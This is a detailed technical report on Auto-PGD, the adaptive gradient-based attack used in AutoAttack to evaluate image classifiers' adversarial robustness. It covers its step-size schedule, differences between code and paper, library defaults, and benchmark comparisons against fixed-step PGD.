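# Auto-PGD: the adaptive adversarial attack and its use as a standard test of robustness

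## What a robustness evaluation measures and how plain PGD works

Auto-PGD (APGD) is an algorithm that searches for small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as an improved version of projected gradient descent (PGD), then the most popular attack for this purpose. APGD is mainly used to test claims that a classifier withstands deliberate tampering. For an image classifier, the usual evidence is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to alter each one to cause an error. APGD is a major part of AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of attacks that has become a standard test.

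### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a set limit, so that the model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to a 1988 paper and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 Christian Szegedy, Battista Biggio and their respective colleagues independently found that gradient-based optimization produces such inputs efficiently, for neural networks as well as linear models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that on some datasets people could not tell the altered images from the originals, and that one altered image often fooled several different classifiers.

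The limit on the attacker belongs to the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use this term broadly, for all assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they point out that without one a claim of robustness is often impossible to falsify. Croce and Hein use it more narrowly, for the set of changes the attacker may make. For an image x with d numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that set is usually

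{ z in [0, 1]^d : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε }

where ε is the radius and ‖·‖ is some norm, a measure of the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The choice matters a good deal. In ℓ1, moving one number by 0.5 costs exactly as much as moving fifty numbers by 0.01 each; in ℓ2 the single large change costs about seven times as much; in ℓ∞ it costs fifty times as much.

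Most published evaluations use a few image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny color photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes). *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, fixes the radius at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for both CIFAR sets, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The denominator is 255 because image files store color as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A radius of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel's red, green and blue values by up to 8 levels each, all at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a shift of about 2.3 levels per value if the attacker changes them all equally, or 127 levels if the attacker changes just one.

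Researchers pick these radii so that the correct label should stay the same anywhere inside the limit. Much larger radii make no sense because, as Carlini and colleagues note, an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform gray rectangle. Even sensible radii describe a rather artificial attacker. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the real attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimization. Robustness to small norm-bounded changes is therefore a minimum requirement, and Carlini and colleagues defend it as one because a model that lacks it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

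In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Robustness evaluations normally assume a white-box attacker, because a model that resists one also resists a black-box attacker, but the reverse does not hold. An attack can also be untargeted, which means it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, or targeted, which means it aims for one particular wrong class.

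### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share for which it answers correctly at every point the threat model allows. This is hard to measure because random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

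Exact methods exist, but they scale badly. Many networks consist of linear layers joined by ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and easy to analyze. With n units, however, there can be up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) got further in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* by proving that many units can never switch within the allowed region and dropping them from the search. For one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, they obtained the first exact figure by finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test samples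 and proving that the rest had none. Their verifier also found adversarial examples that a strong gradient-based attack missed.

These tools have since improved but have not closed the gap. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call verification an open problem. Their competition, won by the tool α,β-CROWN, sets a time limit for each question and gives no points for questions a tool leaves unresolved. Certification methods that need less compute prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that this bound is often far below the true value, especially for models trained without the certification.

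In practice, evaluators therefore test robustness by attacking the model. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that input. If the attack fails, the evaluator counts the input as robust, even though a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on the true value, and a weaker attack makes the model look better. The error can be large. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-attacked two defenses. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to below 10%, and that of High-level Guided Denoiser, an ImageNet defense, fell from 75% to 0%.

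### Projected gradient descent

PGD treats the search for an adversarial example as a maximization problem. It needs a loss L(z, y) that grows as the model becomes less sure of the correct class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The attack then looks for the allowed z with the highest loss by repeating one update:

zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ + α · gₖ)

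Here α is the step size, gₖ is the direction of steepest ascent at the current point, and P is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

The steepest direction depends on the norm. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines g as the vector v with norm at most 1 that maximizes v · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In ℓ∞, each coordinate of v can independently range from −1 to 1, so g is the sign of the gradient, +1 or −1 in each coordinate. In ℓ2, g is the gradient divided by its length. To project in ℓ∞, PGD clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value; in ℓ2, it shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. For images, clipping to the range from 0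 to 1 keeps the result a valid image.

We can follow plain PGD by hand on a classifier with two inputs. Its score is s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.4, and it predicts class A when s is positive and class B otherwise. The cross-entropy loss for class A is log(1 + e^(−s)). The original input is (0.6, 0.4), which belongs to class A and has s = 0.6. The gradient of the loss is −p · (3, −4), where p is the predicted probability of class B, so its sign is (−1, +1) at every point. The attack uses an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, a step size of 0.08 and a random starting point inside the allowed square, in this case (0.63, 0.36).

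| Step | After the gradient step | After projection | Score s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.63, 0.36) | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.44) | (0.55, 0.44) | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 2 | (0.47, 0.52) | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.10 | 0.74 |
| 3 | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.10 | 0.74 |

The second step moves the input outside the square, the projection returns it to the corner, and the classifier now outputs B. If we had stopped after one step, or taken three steps of 0.01 (which only brings s down to 0.64), we would have wrongly recorded this input as robust.

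The same radius in ℓ2 gives a different result. The normalized gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Starting from the original input, one step of 0.08 reaches (0.552, 0.464), where s = 0.2. A second step lands 0.16 away from the original, and the projection pulls it back to (0.54, 0.48), where s = 0.1. The classifier still predicts A. For a linear score, unlike a deep network, we can check that no ℓ2 change of length 0.1 lowers s by more than 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so this time the attack failed because the classifier is robust within this radius.

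PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues made it iterative. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from random points and argued for treating it as the standard attack. Their main evidence came from random restarts, which rerun the whole attack from new random points. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

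The clustering is striking, but it concerns a few images, and a small difference in loss can still determine whether an input crosses the boundary. In Mądry and colleagues' own results, the measured accuracy of the same model fell as the attack got stronger. Their robust MNIST model at radius 0.3 had an accuracy of 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, 90.4% with 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps. Their CIFAR-10 model at radius 8/255 had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps.

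They trained these models by adversarial training, in which every training step runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights to classify the resulting images correctly. This is a min-max problem, in which the attack maximizes the loss over allowed changes to the image and the training minimizes that maximum over the network's weights. Three years later, Croce and Hein listed adversarial training among the few defenses that nobody had broken.

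### Defenses that did not last

Most others fared worse, often because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Multiplying the two-input classifier's score by 1,000 is enough to cause this. Every decision stays the same, but the probability of class B at the starting point becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD never leaves the starting point.

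Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness and had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Some used operations without a usable derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks designed to get around these obstacles broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Adversarial training, one of the two defenses that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

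Carlini and colleagues responded to this record with a long checklist for evaluators, which includes trying several step sizes, starting from random points, and confirming that doubling the number of iterations does not improve the attack. They warned that different settings can change an attack's success rate by orders of magnitude, and that default settings, tuned on older defenses, may fail on a new one. They also counted roughly one paper re-testing defenses for every ten that proposed them.

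Evaluations did become more careful. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defenses from the main conferences, nearly all of which came with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defense. They still circumvented all thirteen using techniques already in the literature. They concluded that the evaluation method was at fault, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

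Croce and Hein argued that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still misjudge a defense's robustness, because no available test worked reliably without being retuned for each defense. They attributed many of PGD's failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, which evaluators routinely left unchanged, and set out to build a version whose only free parameter was the number of iterations.

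## How Auto-PGD sets its step size and restarts from the best point

Croce and Hein built APGD around three faults they found in plain PGD. The most obvious is the fixed step. In ℓ∞, an update moves every input value by exactly the step size, however steep or flat the loss is, unless the projection shortens the move. Suppose the loss peaks when one color value is 5 levels above its original setting. With a step of 2 levels, PGD tries 2, 4 and 6, then alternates between 4 and 6 until the run ends. With a step of a quarter of a level, it reaches the peak after 20 iterations but may never cross a dip to a higher peak. A fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and the result depends heavily on the step size the evaluator picks.

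PGD also ignores its budget, the number of iterations the evaluator allows. Its fifth iteration is the same in a 20-iteration run as in a 1,000-iteration run. Croce and Hein found that the loss leveled off after a few iterations for all but extremely small steps, and that those small steps ended up doing no better, so a long run is not necessarily a strong attack. Finally, PGD doesn't check whether the loss is rising, so if its updates are overshooting, it doesn't correct them.

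Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size according to its progress. It starts with steps long enough to cross the whole allowed set, checks its progress at set fractions of the iteration budget, and halves the step size only if progress has been poor. Each time it halves the step size, it returns to the best point found so far. The search therefore shifts gradually from exploring the allowed set to refining one promising spot.

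### The update with momentum

APGD keeps PGD's gradient step and adds momentum, a share of the previous movement. With z, g and P as in plain PGD and a step size αₖ that can now change, one iteration is

uₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ + αₖ · gₖ)

zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ + 0.75 · (uₖ₊₁ − zₖ) + 0.25 · (zₖ − zₖ₋₁))

The first line is an ordinary PGD update. The second combines three quarters of that update's movement with a quarter of the movement from the previous iteration. Because the result can land outside the allowed set, APGD projects a second time. The first iteration has no earlier movement, so it makes the full PGD update to u₁.

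In the original paper, Croce and Hein write η for the step size and α for the momentum weight of 0.75. Their pseudocode shows the raw gradient where this report uses g, and only the appendix explains that the attack uses the same normalized directions as plain PGD. A programmer who followed the pseudocode exactly would get steps that grow or shrink with the size of the gradient.

Because the weights 0.75 and 0.25 add up to 1, the movement per iteration settles at exactly α if the gradient keeps pointing the same way and no limit interferes. If the gradient flips at every iteration, the movement settles at 0.6α. Momentum therefore damps back-and-forth motion without changing the size of steady movement, which suits the early iterations, where the steps are very large.

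APGD's first steps are large because it starts at α = 2ε, the full width of the range open to each value in ℓ∞. A plain gradient step of that size moves any value all the way to the limit in the gradient's direction. For example, with ε = 8/255, a color value might start 3.2 levels above its original setting. If the gradient points down, then up, then down again, plain PGD with this step size would move the value to −8, +8 and −8 levels from the original. APGD also goes to −8 at first, since the first iteration has no momentum. The next iteration adds 0.75 of the new step and 0.25 of the previous move, which gives −8 + 0.75 · 16 − 0.25 · 11.2 = 1.2, and the one after that gives −3.4. The value still moves far, but it doesn't just jump between the two limits.

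### When the step shrinks

APGD considers a halving only at checkpoints. For a budget of N iterations, checkpoint j falls at iteration pⱼ · N, rounded up, where

p₀ = 0,  p₁ = 0.22,  pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

The first period lasts 22% of the budget, and each later one is shorter than the last by 3% of the budget, down to a minimum of 6%. Croce and Hein wanted a long first phase because random restarts had helped ordinary PGD so much, which they took as evidence that covering the whole allowed set helps. They wanted more frequent checks later because small steps tend to raise the loss often but only slightly. They do not explain the minimum, though a success rate computed over two or three steps would mean very little.

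At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds.

Condition 1 holds if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. A step that is too long overshoots, so the loss falls about as often as it rises. If the loss rises most of the time, the step size is probably about right and doesn't need to change.

Condition 2 holds if APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found so far has not increased since then. It is meant to catch cycles. For example, a search might cycle repeatedly through five points with losses of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Four in five updates raise the loss, so Condition 1 never holds, but the highest loss stays at 1.4. More generally, Condition 1 counts increases in the loss but ignores their size, so it can fail to hold even when a few large drops outweigh many small gains. Condition 2 partly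 compensates for this. After a halving, the new step size gets one full period before Condition 2 can halve it again. Condition 1 has no such delay and can halve the step at several checkpoints in a row.

With 100 iterations and ε = 8/255, the first step size is 16/255, and the rules give this timetable:

| Checkpoint | Updates since the last one | Condition 1 holds at or below | Step size (in 255ths) if every checkpoint halves it |
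|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 16 successes | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 14 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 11 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 7 | 1/2 |
| 87 | 7 | 5 | 1/4 |
| 93 | 6 | 4 | 1/8 |
| 99 | 6 | 4 | 1/16 |

At the first checkpoint, APGD halves the step if 16 or fewer of the 22 updates succeeded, because the threshold is 75%, or 16.5. If it halves the step at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step ends up at ε/64, an eighth of one color level. A halving at iteration 99 comes too late to have much effect.

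In an invented run, the loss at the random starting point is 0.40, and the first 22 updates produce these losses: 0.71, 0.66, 0.83, 0.95, 0.90, 1.02, 1.10, 0.97, 1.08, 1.19, 1.12, 1.05, 1.17, 1.24, 1.31, 1.14, 1.22, 1.09, 1.18, 1.26, 1.15, 1.12. The search has found better regions but keeps jumping past them. Only 13 of the 22 updates raised the loss, so Condition 1 holds. APGD halves the step to 8/255, discards the current point, where the loss is 1.12, and continues from the point it reached at update 15, where the loss was 1.31.

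With the shorter step, the next 19 losses are 1.36, 1.41, 1.39, 1.44, 1.47, 1.50, 1.48, 1.51, 1.53, 1.55, 1.52, 1.54, 1.56, 1.57, 1.59, 1.60, 1.61, 1.63, 1.60. This time 15 updates raised the loss, and 14 or fewer would have triggered a halving. Condition 2 also fails, because the best loss has increased and APGD halved the step at the last checkpoint. The step therefore stays at 8/255. The search continues from the latest point, with loss 1.60, instead of the best point, with loss 1.63, because APGD returns to the best point only when it halves the step.

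Now suppose that 12 of the 16 updates up to iteration 57 raise the loss, but none raises it above 1.63. Twelve is exactly 75% of 16, so Condition 1 as published does not hold. Condition 2 holds because the step size did not change at iteration 41 and the highest loss is still 1.63. APGD therefore cuts the step size to 4/255 and returns to the point it reached at update 40.

None of this helps when the gradient is exactly zero, as it was for the two-input classifier whose score we multiplied by 1,000. Only a different loss can help there, because the input does not move at any step size. APGD does not count an unchanged loss as a rise, so at the first checkpoint it halves its step and returns to its best point, which is still the starting point, and it continues this way until the end.

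### How much the constants matter

Croce and Hein call APGD parameter-free in the sense that its parameters are fixed. They chose the factor of 2 in the first step, the two values of 0.75 and the three numbers behind the checkpoints. They give reasons for the general shape of the schedule but not for these exact values. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) calls the three checkpoint constants "magic numbers" and uses an automatic tuner to look for better ones on five robust CIFAR-10 models.

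The new constants set the first period at 43% of the iteration budget and shorten each later period by 24% of the budget, down to a minimum of 8%. In a 100-iteration run, the checkpoints would fall at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, making the initial exploration almost twice as long as before. On the same five models, the new constants lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.03 to 0.21 percentage points with one loss. With another loss, the change ranged from a drop of 0.16 points to a rise of 0.01.

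Yamamura and colleagues ran this test on an attack that uses APGD's step-size rule but chooses directions by the conjugate gradient method, so the figures apply only loosely to APGD. They still suggest that the exact schedule matters little as long as the steps start long and end short. The longer exploration phase may be a small improvement, but it has not replaced the original. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) still describes APGD with all its 2020 constants unchanged. The main exception is ℓ1, for which Croce and Hein (2021) devised a different adaptive rule.

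### How the schedule stretches

Since the checkpoints are fractions of the iteration budget, a longer run spends more iterations at each step size, including the initial 2ε used for exploration. With 1,000 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 220, 410, 570, 700, 800, 870, 930 and 990. There are still only eight, so the larger budget does not give finer steps at the end.

Stopping a 1,000-iteration APGD run at iteration 100 gives a different result from a 100-iteration run, because the longer run has not yet reached its first checkpoint and is still taking steps as wide as the allowed set. An evaluator comparing iteration budgets therefore has to run APGD separately for each one. With fixed-step PGD, one long run is enough because it contains all the shorter runs.

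### Two kinds of restart

The word "restart" has two meanings in this literature. In a best-point restart, which happens within a run, APGD returns to the highest-loss point found so far, halves the step size, and continues for the remaining iterations. Croce and Hein reason that a smaller step makes the search more local, so the search should continue around the best candidate. Returning to that point takes almost no extra computation because the code has already stored its gradient.

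A random restart, as in plain PGD, is a new run. It resets the step size to 2ε, discards the old best point and uses the full number of iterations again. Five runs take up to five times as much computation as one. They usually take less in the released AutoAttack code, because each new run attacks only the images that the classifier still classifies correctly.

Returning to the best point narrows the search, so it cannot make up for an exploration phase spent in a poor region. A random restart can, because it may begin somewhere better, but it does not refine a promising point from the previous run.

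Random restarts are not always counted the same way. Croce and Hein describe one of the APGD runs in AutoAttack as having no random restarts. In Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, the same single run is listed as one random restart, which is the default. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) also counts every run from an initial point as a restart. Its five restarts are five runs in total, the first from the center of the allowed set and the other four from random points. "One restart" in a robustness evaluation can therefore mean either one run or two.

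### Where the code departs from the paper

The published algorithm describes an attack on one image. The released code attacks a batch of images together but keeps a separate step size, best point and count of successes for each image. The images share only the timing of the checkpoints. At iteration 80, one image may still have a step size of 2ε while another's has fallen to ε/8. This is the right reading of the algorithm, because using one step size for the whole batch would make each image's result depend on the other images in the batch.

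The pseudocode and the code differ slightly in when they test whether to halve the step size. In the pseudocode, APGD makes one more update after the checkpoint iteration, then tests the conditions, and replaces the new point with the best one if it halves the step size. That extra update is discarded unless it found a new best point. The code tests the conditions right after the checkpoint iteration and, if it halves the step size, takes its next step from the best point. Neither version clears the momentum, so the first update after a return to the best point still includes a quarter of that jump, as if the jump had been an ordinary update.

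The paper and the code also differ on Condition 1: the paper halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates in a period raised the loss, while the code also halves it at exactly 75%. A rate of exactly 75% is possible only if the number of updates in the period is a multiple of four. In a 100-iteration run, the only such period is the 16 updates before iteration 57. In the invented run, 12 of those 16 updates raised the loss, so Condition 1 would hold in the code but not in the paper. With 200 or 1,000 iterations, a rate of exactly 75% is possible at five of the eight checkpoints.

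The code's handling of the first update looks accidental. To count successes, the code compares each loss with the previous one in a stored list, but the list omits the loss at the starting point. For the first update, the code therefore reads position −1, which in Python is the last entry of the list and still holds its initial value of zero. Cross-entropy is positive, so the first update practically always counts as a success, even if the loss fell. The DLR loss, which APGD also commonly uses, stays at or below zero while the classifier is right, so the first update counts as a failure unless it has already caused a misclassification. Torchattacks has the same behavior. The error can change the success count by one at the first checkpoint and has no effect after that.

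As published, Condition 2 can hold at the first checkpoint if the first 22 updates have failed to improve on the starting point. The code rules this out by starting as though it had just halved the step. The difference rarely matters, because a run that has made no progress after 22 updates will nearly always meet Condition 1.

A more useful departure concerns the output. The published algorithm returns the point with the highest loss, but the model does not always misclassify that point. Suppose that at one point a three-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.45 and 0.15. It misclassifies this point, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. At another point the probabilities are 0.34 for the correct class and 0.33 for each of the others, so the model is right even though the cross-entropy is higher, at 1.08. An attack that kept only the second point would report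 a failure after having found an adversarial example.

The released code stores both the highest-loss point, which it uses to guide the search, and the latest misclassified point, which it returns by default. An image counts as broken if any point in the run is misclassified, including the random starting point. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack implementations, that many attacks instead return only the last point they reached, which may not be the best.

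The code also computes one gradient before the loop begins, to get a direction for the first update. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) changed only this opening phase, using cross-entropy there and the DLR loss in the main loop. On one CIFAR-10 model, measured robust accuracy fell from 68.23% with DLR throughout to 67.67% with this change.

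That is a surprisingly large effect for one gradient out of about a hundred. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attribute it to a better starting direction, and they may be right. Another possible cause is that the opening phase also supplies the first loss value that later points must exceed, and the two losses have different scales. Unless the modified code resets that value, the change also affects which points count as the best so far, and so where the search returns to. They don't say whether the code resets it.

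### Small budgets and library defaults

For 100 iterations, the paper and the code have identical checkpoints. For small or uneven budgets, the checkpoints can differ because the paper rounds each one up, while the code rounds the period lengths down to whole numbers and keeps both the reduction in period length and the minimum length at one iteration or more.

| Iterations | Checkpoints by the published formula | Checkpoints in the code |
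|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 50 | 11, 21, 29, 35, 40, 44, 47, 50 | 11, 21, 30, 38, 45 |
| 100 | 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93, 99 | 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93, 99 |

In a 50-iteration run, the code can halve the step size at most five times, so it never falls below ε/16. The published formula would allow a step size as small as ε/64.

The row for 10 iterations matters more because 10 is the default in Torchattacks, whereas AutoAttack runs 100. With 10 iterations, the long exploration phase shrinks to two updates at the full step of 2ε, and APGD then reaches a checkpoint after every update. Each of these later checkpoints applies the 75% threshold to a single update, so one fall in the loss is enough to halve the step. An evaluator who keeps the default is using APGD's formulas with hardly any of its intended schedule, and the resulting robust accuracy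 is likely to look too high next to a figure from AutoAttack.

Other libraries' implementations of APGD also differ from the original. Cinà and colleagues compared attack implementations using a score they call optimality. They ran every attack on the same models with at most 2,000 queries per image and measured how quickly accuracy fell as the perturbation radius grew. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result that any tested attack found for each image. For APGD in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 97.5% and the version in the widely used library ART scored 77.5%. In ℓ1, the scores were 90.9% and about 26%.

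They inspected the code and found that ART starts five random runs by default, where the original starts one. The extra runs should make the attack stronger in an evaluation at one fixed radius. But the benchmark looks for the smallest radius at which each image can be broken, under a cap on queries, and five runs at one radius use up the queries before the search gets to smaller radii. Part of the gap therefore comes from the benchmark's rules, and it does not show that ART's version would do as badly in an ordinary evaluation. The ℓ1 figures are even harder to interpret, because the 90.9% is for the version that Croce and Hein redesigned for that norm.

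The implementations also differ in their default loss. The original code uses cross-entropy, while AdvLib, a third library, uses DLR. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, AdvLib's version scored 97% and the original scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues mention the different losses alongside this gap but did not test whether they caused it. The two versions scored about equally on CIFAR-10 with the same difference in loss, so something else may be involved.

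In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it. Much of this audit is quick for APGD. The evaluator can set the number of iterations to 100, explicitly set the number of runs and the loss, and print the step size for a few images after each update. The step size should change only after iterations 22, 41, 57 and so on, and at different times for different images. The evaluator can also confirm that the attack returns a misclassified input whenever it has found one during the run.

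## How much the adaptive step gains over a fixed step

Croce and Hein first compared APGD with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the adversarially trained models of Mądry and colleagues and models trained with TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training. They gave PGD the same momentum as APGD and ran it for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. They ran APGD separately for 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. On 1,000 test images, they tracked the highest cross-entropy loss found so far and the robust accuracy.

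APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every iteration budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. A larger budget gave APGD a longer exploration phase, so its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. PGD did noticeably worse on MNIST without momentum, but otherwise behaved much the same.

A flat loss curve doesn't show that an attack has found the maximum. In Croce and Hein's experiment, PGD's loss leveled off, yet APGD found higher values. The same limit applies to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), which trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, in three ways: normally, and adversarially at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule then ran 20-step PGD attacks with a step of ε/4. The loss leveled off before the last step, and Durgule took this as evidence that 20 steps were enough. The study did not vary the attack or run APGD, so we can't tell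 how much a better step schedule would have raised the loss.

Durgule also argues that loss curves can hide large differences in robustness, but the evidence compares losses and accuracies at different attack radii. The two adversarially trained models ended with similar mean losses at radius 0.1 (0.388 and 0.440) but had very different robust accuracies at radius 0.2 (8.35% and 68.24%). At radius 0.1, their accuracies were also similar (72.98% and 75.26%).

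### The comparison on 43 models

The larger test covered 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, nearly all from recently published defenses. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five random restarts. They ran each attack with three losses: cross-entropy, the CW loss (the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit) and DLR, which rescales that difference.

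| Loss | Models on which APGD matched or beat all six PGD versions | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Average robust accuracy, best single PGD setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The counts of 32, 37 and 35 wins come from comparing APGD with the best of the six versions on each model. To find that best version, an evaluator would have to run all six, which takes up to six times as much computation as APGD. The averages show how well a single setting does when an evaluator chooses it in advance and uses it on every model. The best such setting for all three losses was a step of ε/4 with momentum.

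Even against that single setting, the average gain is only one or two points, and much of it comes from a few models. With cross-entropy, APGD's median gain per model is 0.25 points. APGD lowered the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defense, by Mustafa and colleagues, from 13.33% to 4.48%, which is about a quarter of the total gain. The gain was 0.25 points on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model and 0.02 on several others. For an ordinary adversarially trained model, PGD with a sensible fixed step is nearly as strong as APGD.

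The trouble is that the sensible step differs between models. The following figures are for PGD without momentum and with cross-entropy, on CIFAR-10 defenses by Mądry, Shafahi, Chan and Mustafa, each with colleagues, and by Zhang and Xu:

| Defense | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Shafahi | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
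| Chan | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Mustafa | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

A step of 2ε is the worst choice for the first three and the best for the last two. The choice of step can matter even more with DLR. On one model by Wang and Zhang, PGD without momentum gave a robust accuracy of 61.40% with a step of ε/10 and 38.23% with a step of 2ε, while APGD gave about 40%. An evaluator who used only the small step would have overstated that model's robustness by more than 20 points. APGD's main benefit is that evaluators don't have to find the right step for each model, which matters most for new defenses, where the right step isn't yet known.

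The experiment used only three step sizes for PGD, and a finer grid might have narrowed the difference. None of the six PGD versions shrinks its step on a fixed schedule, so the results do not show how much of APGD's gain comes from choosing when to halve the step and how much comes from shrinking it at all. The results also do not separate the effect of the halving from that of restarting at the best point.

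The adaptive step gained almost nothing over a fixed step in ℓ2, so the evidence for it comes mostly from ℓ∞. On five CIFAR-10 models, APGD and the six versions of PGD never differed by more than 0.16 points in ℓ2 with any of the three losses. On one ImageNet model, the largest gap was 0.4 points, or four images out of 1,000.

### When the step is too short

The clearest recent example of a badly chosen step size comes from outside image classification. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked small neural networks that classify security data. Their earlier study had found PGD weaker than its single-step predecessor, FGSM. This was odd, because PGD repeats FGSM's step and adjusts the direction each time, so they reran PGD with ten steps at five step sizes.

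Their measure is the average accuracy over radii from 0 to 0.30, where a value of 1 means that the attack never causes an error. They scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so the largest radius is 0.3 standard deviations. On UNSW-NB15, a collection of network-traffic records, FGSM brought the average down to 0.713. PGD gave these results:

| PGD step size | Farthest ten steps can move a feature | Average accuracy |
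|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

With the shortest step, the attack barely lowered the network's accuracy from its reported clean value of 0.774. As the second column shows, ten updates at any of the three shortest steps cannot cover a distance of 0.30, so PGD never reaches the edge of the larger allowed sets, while FGSM gets there in one move. At the two longest steps, PGD can reach the edge, and it beats FGSM.

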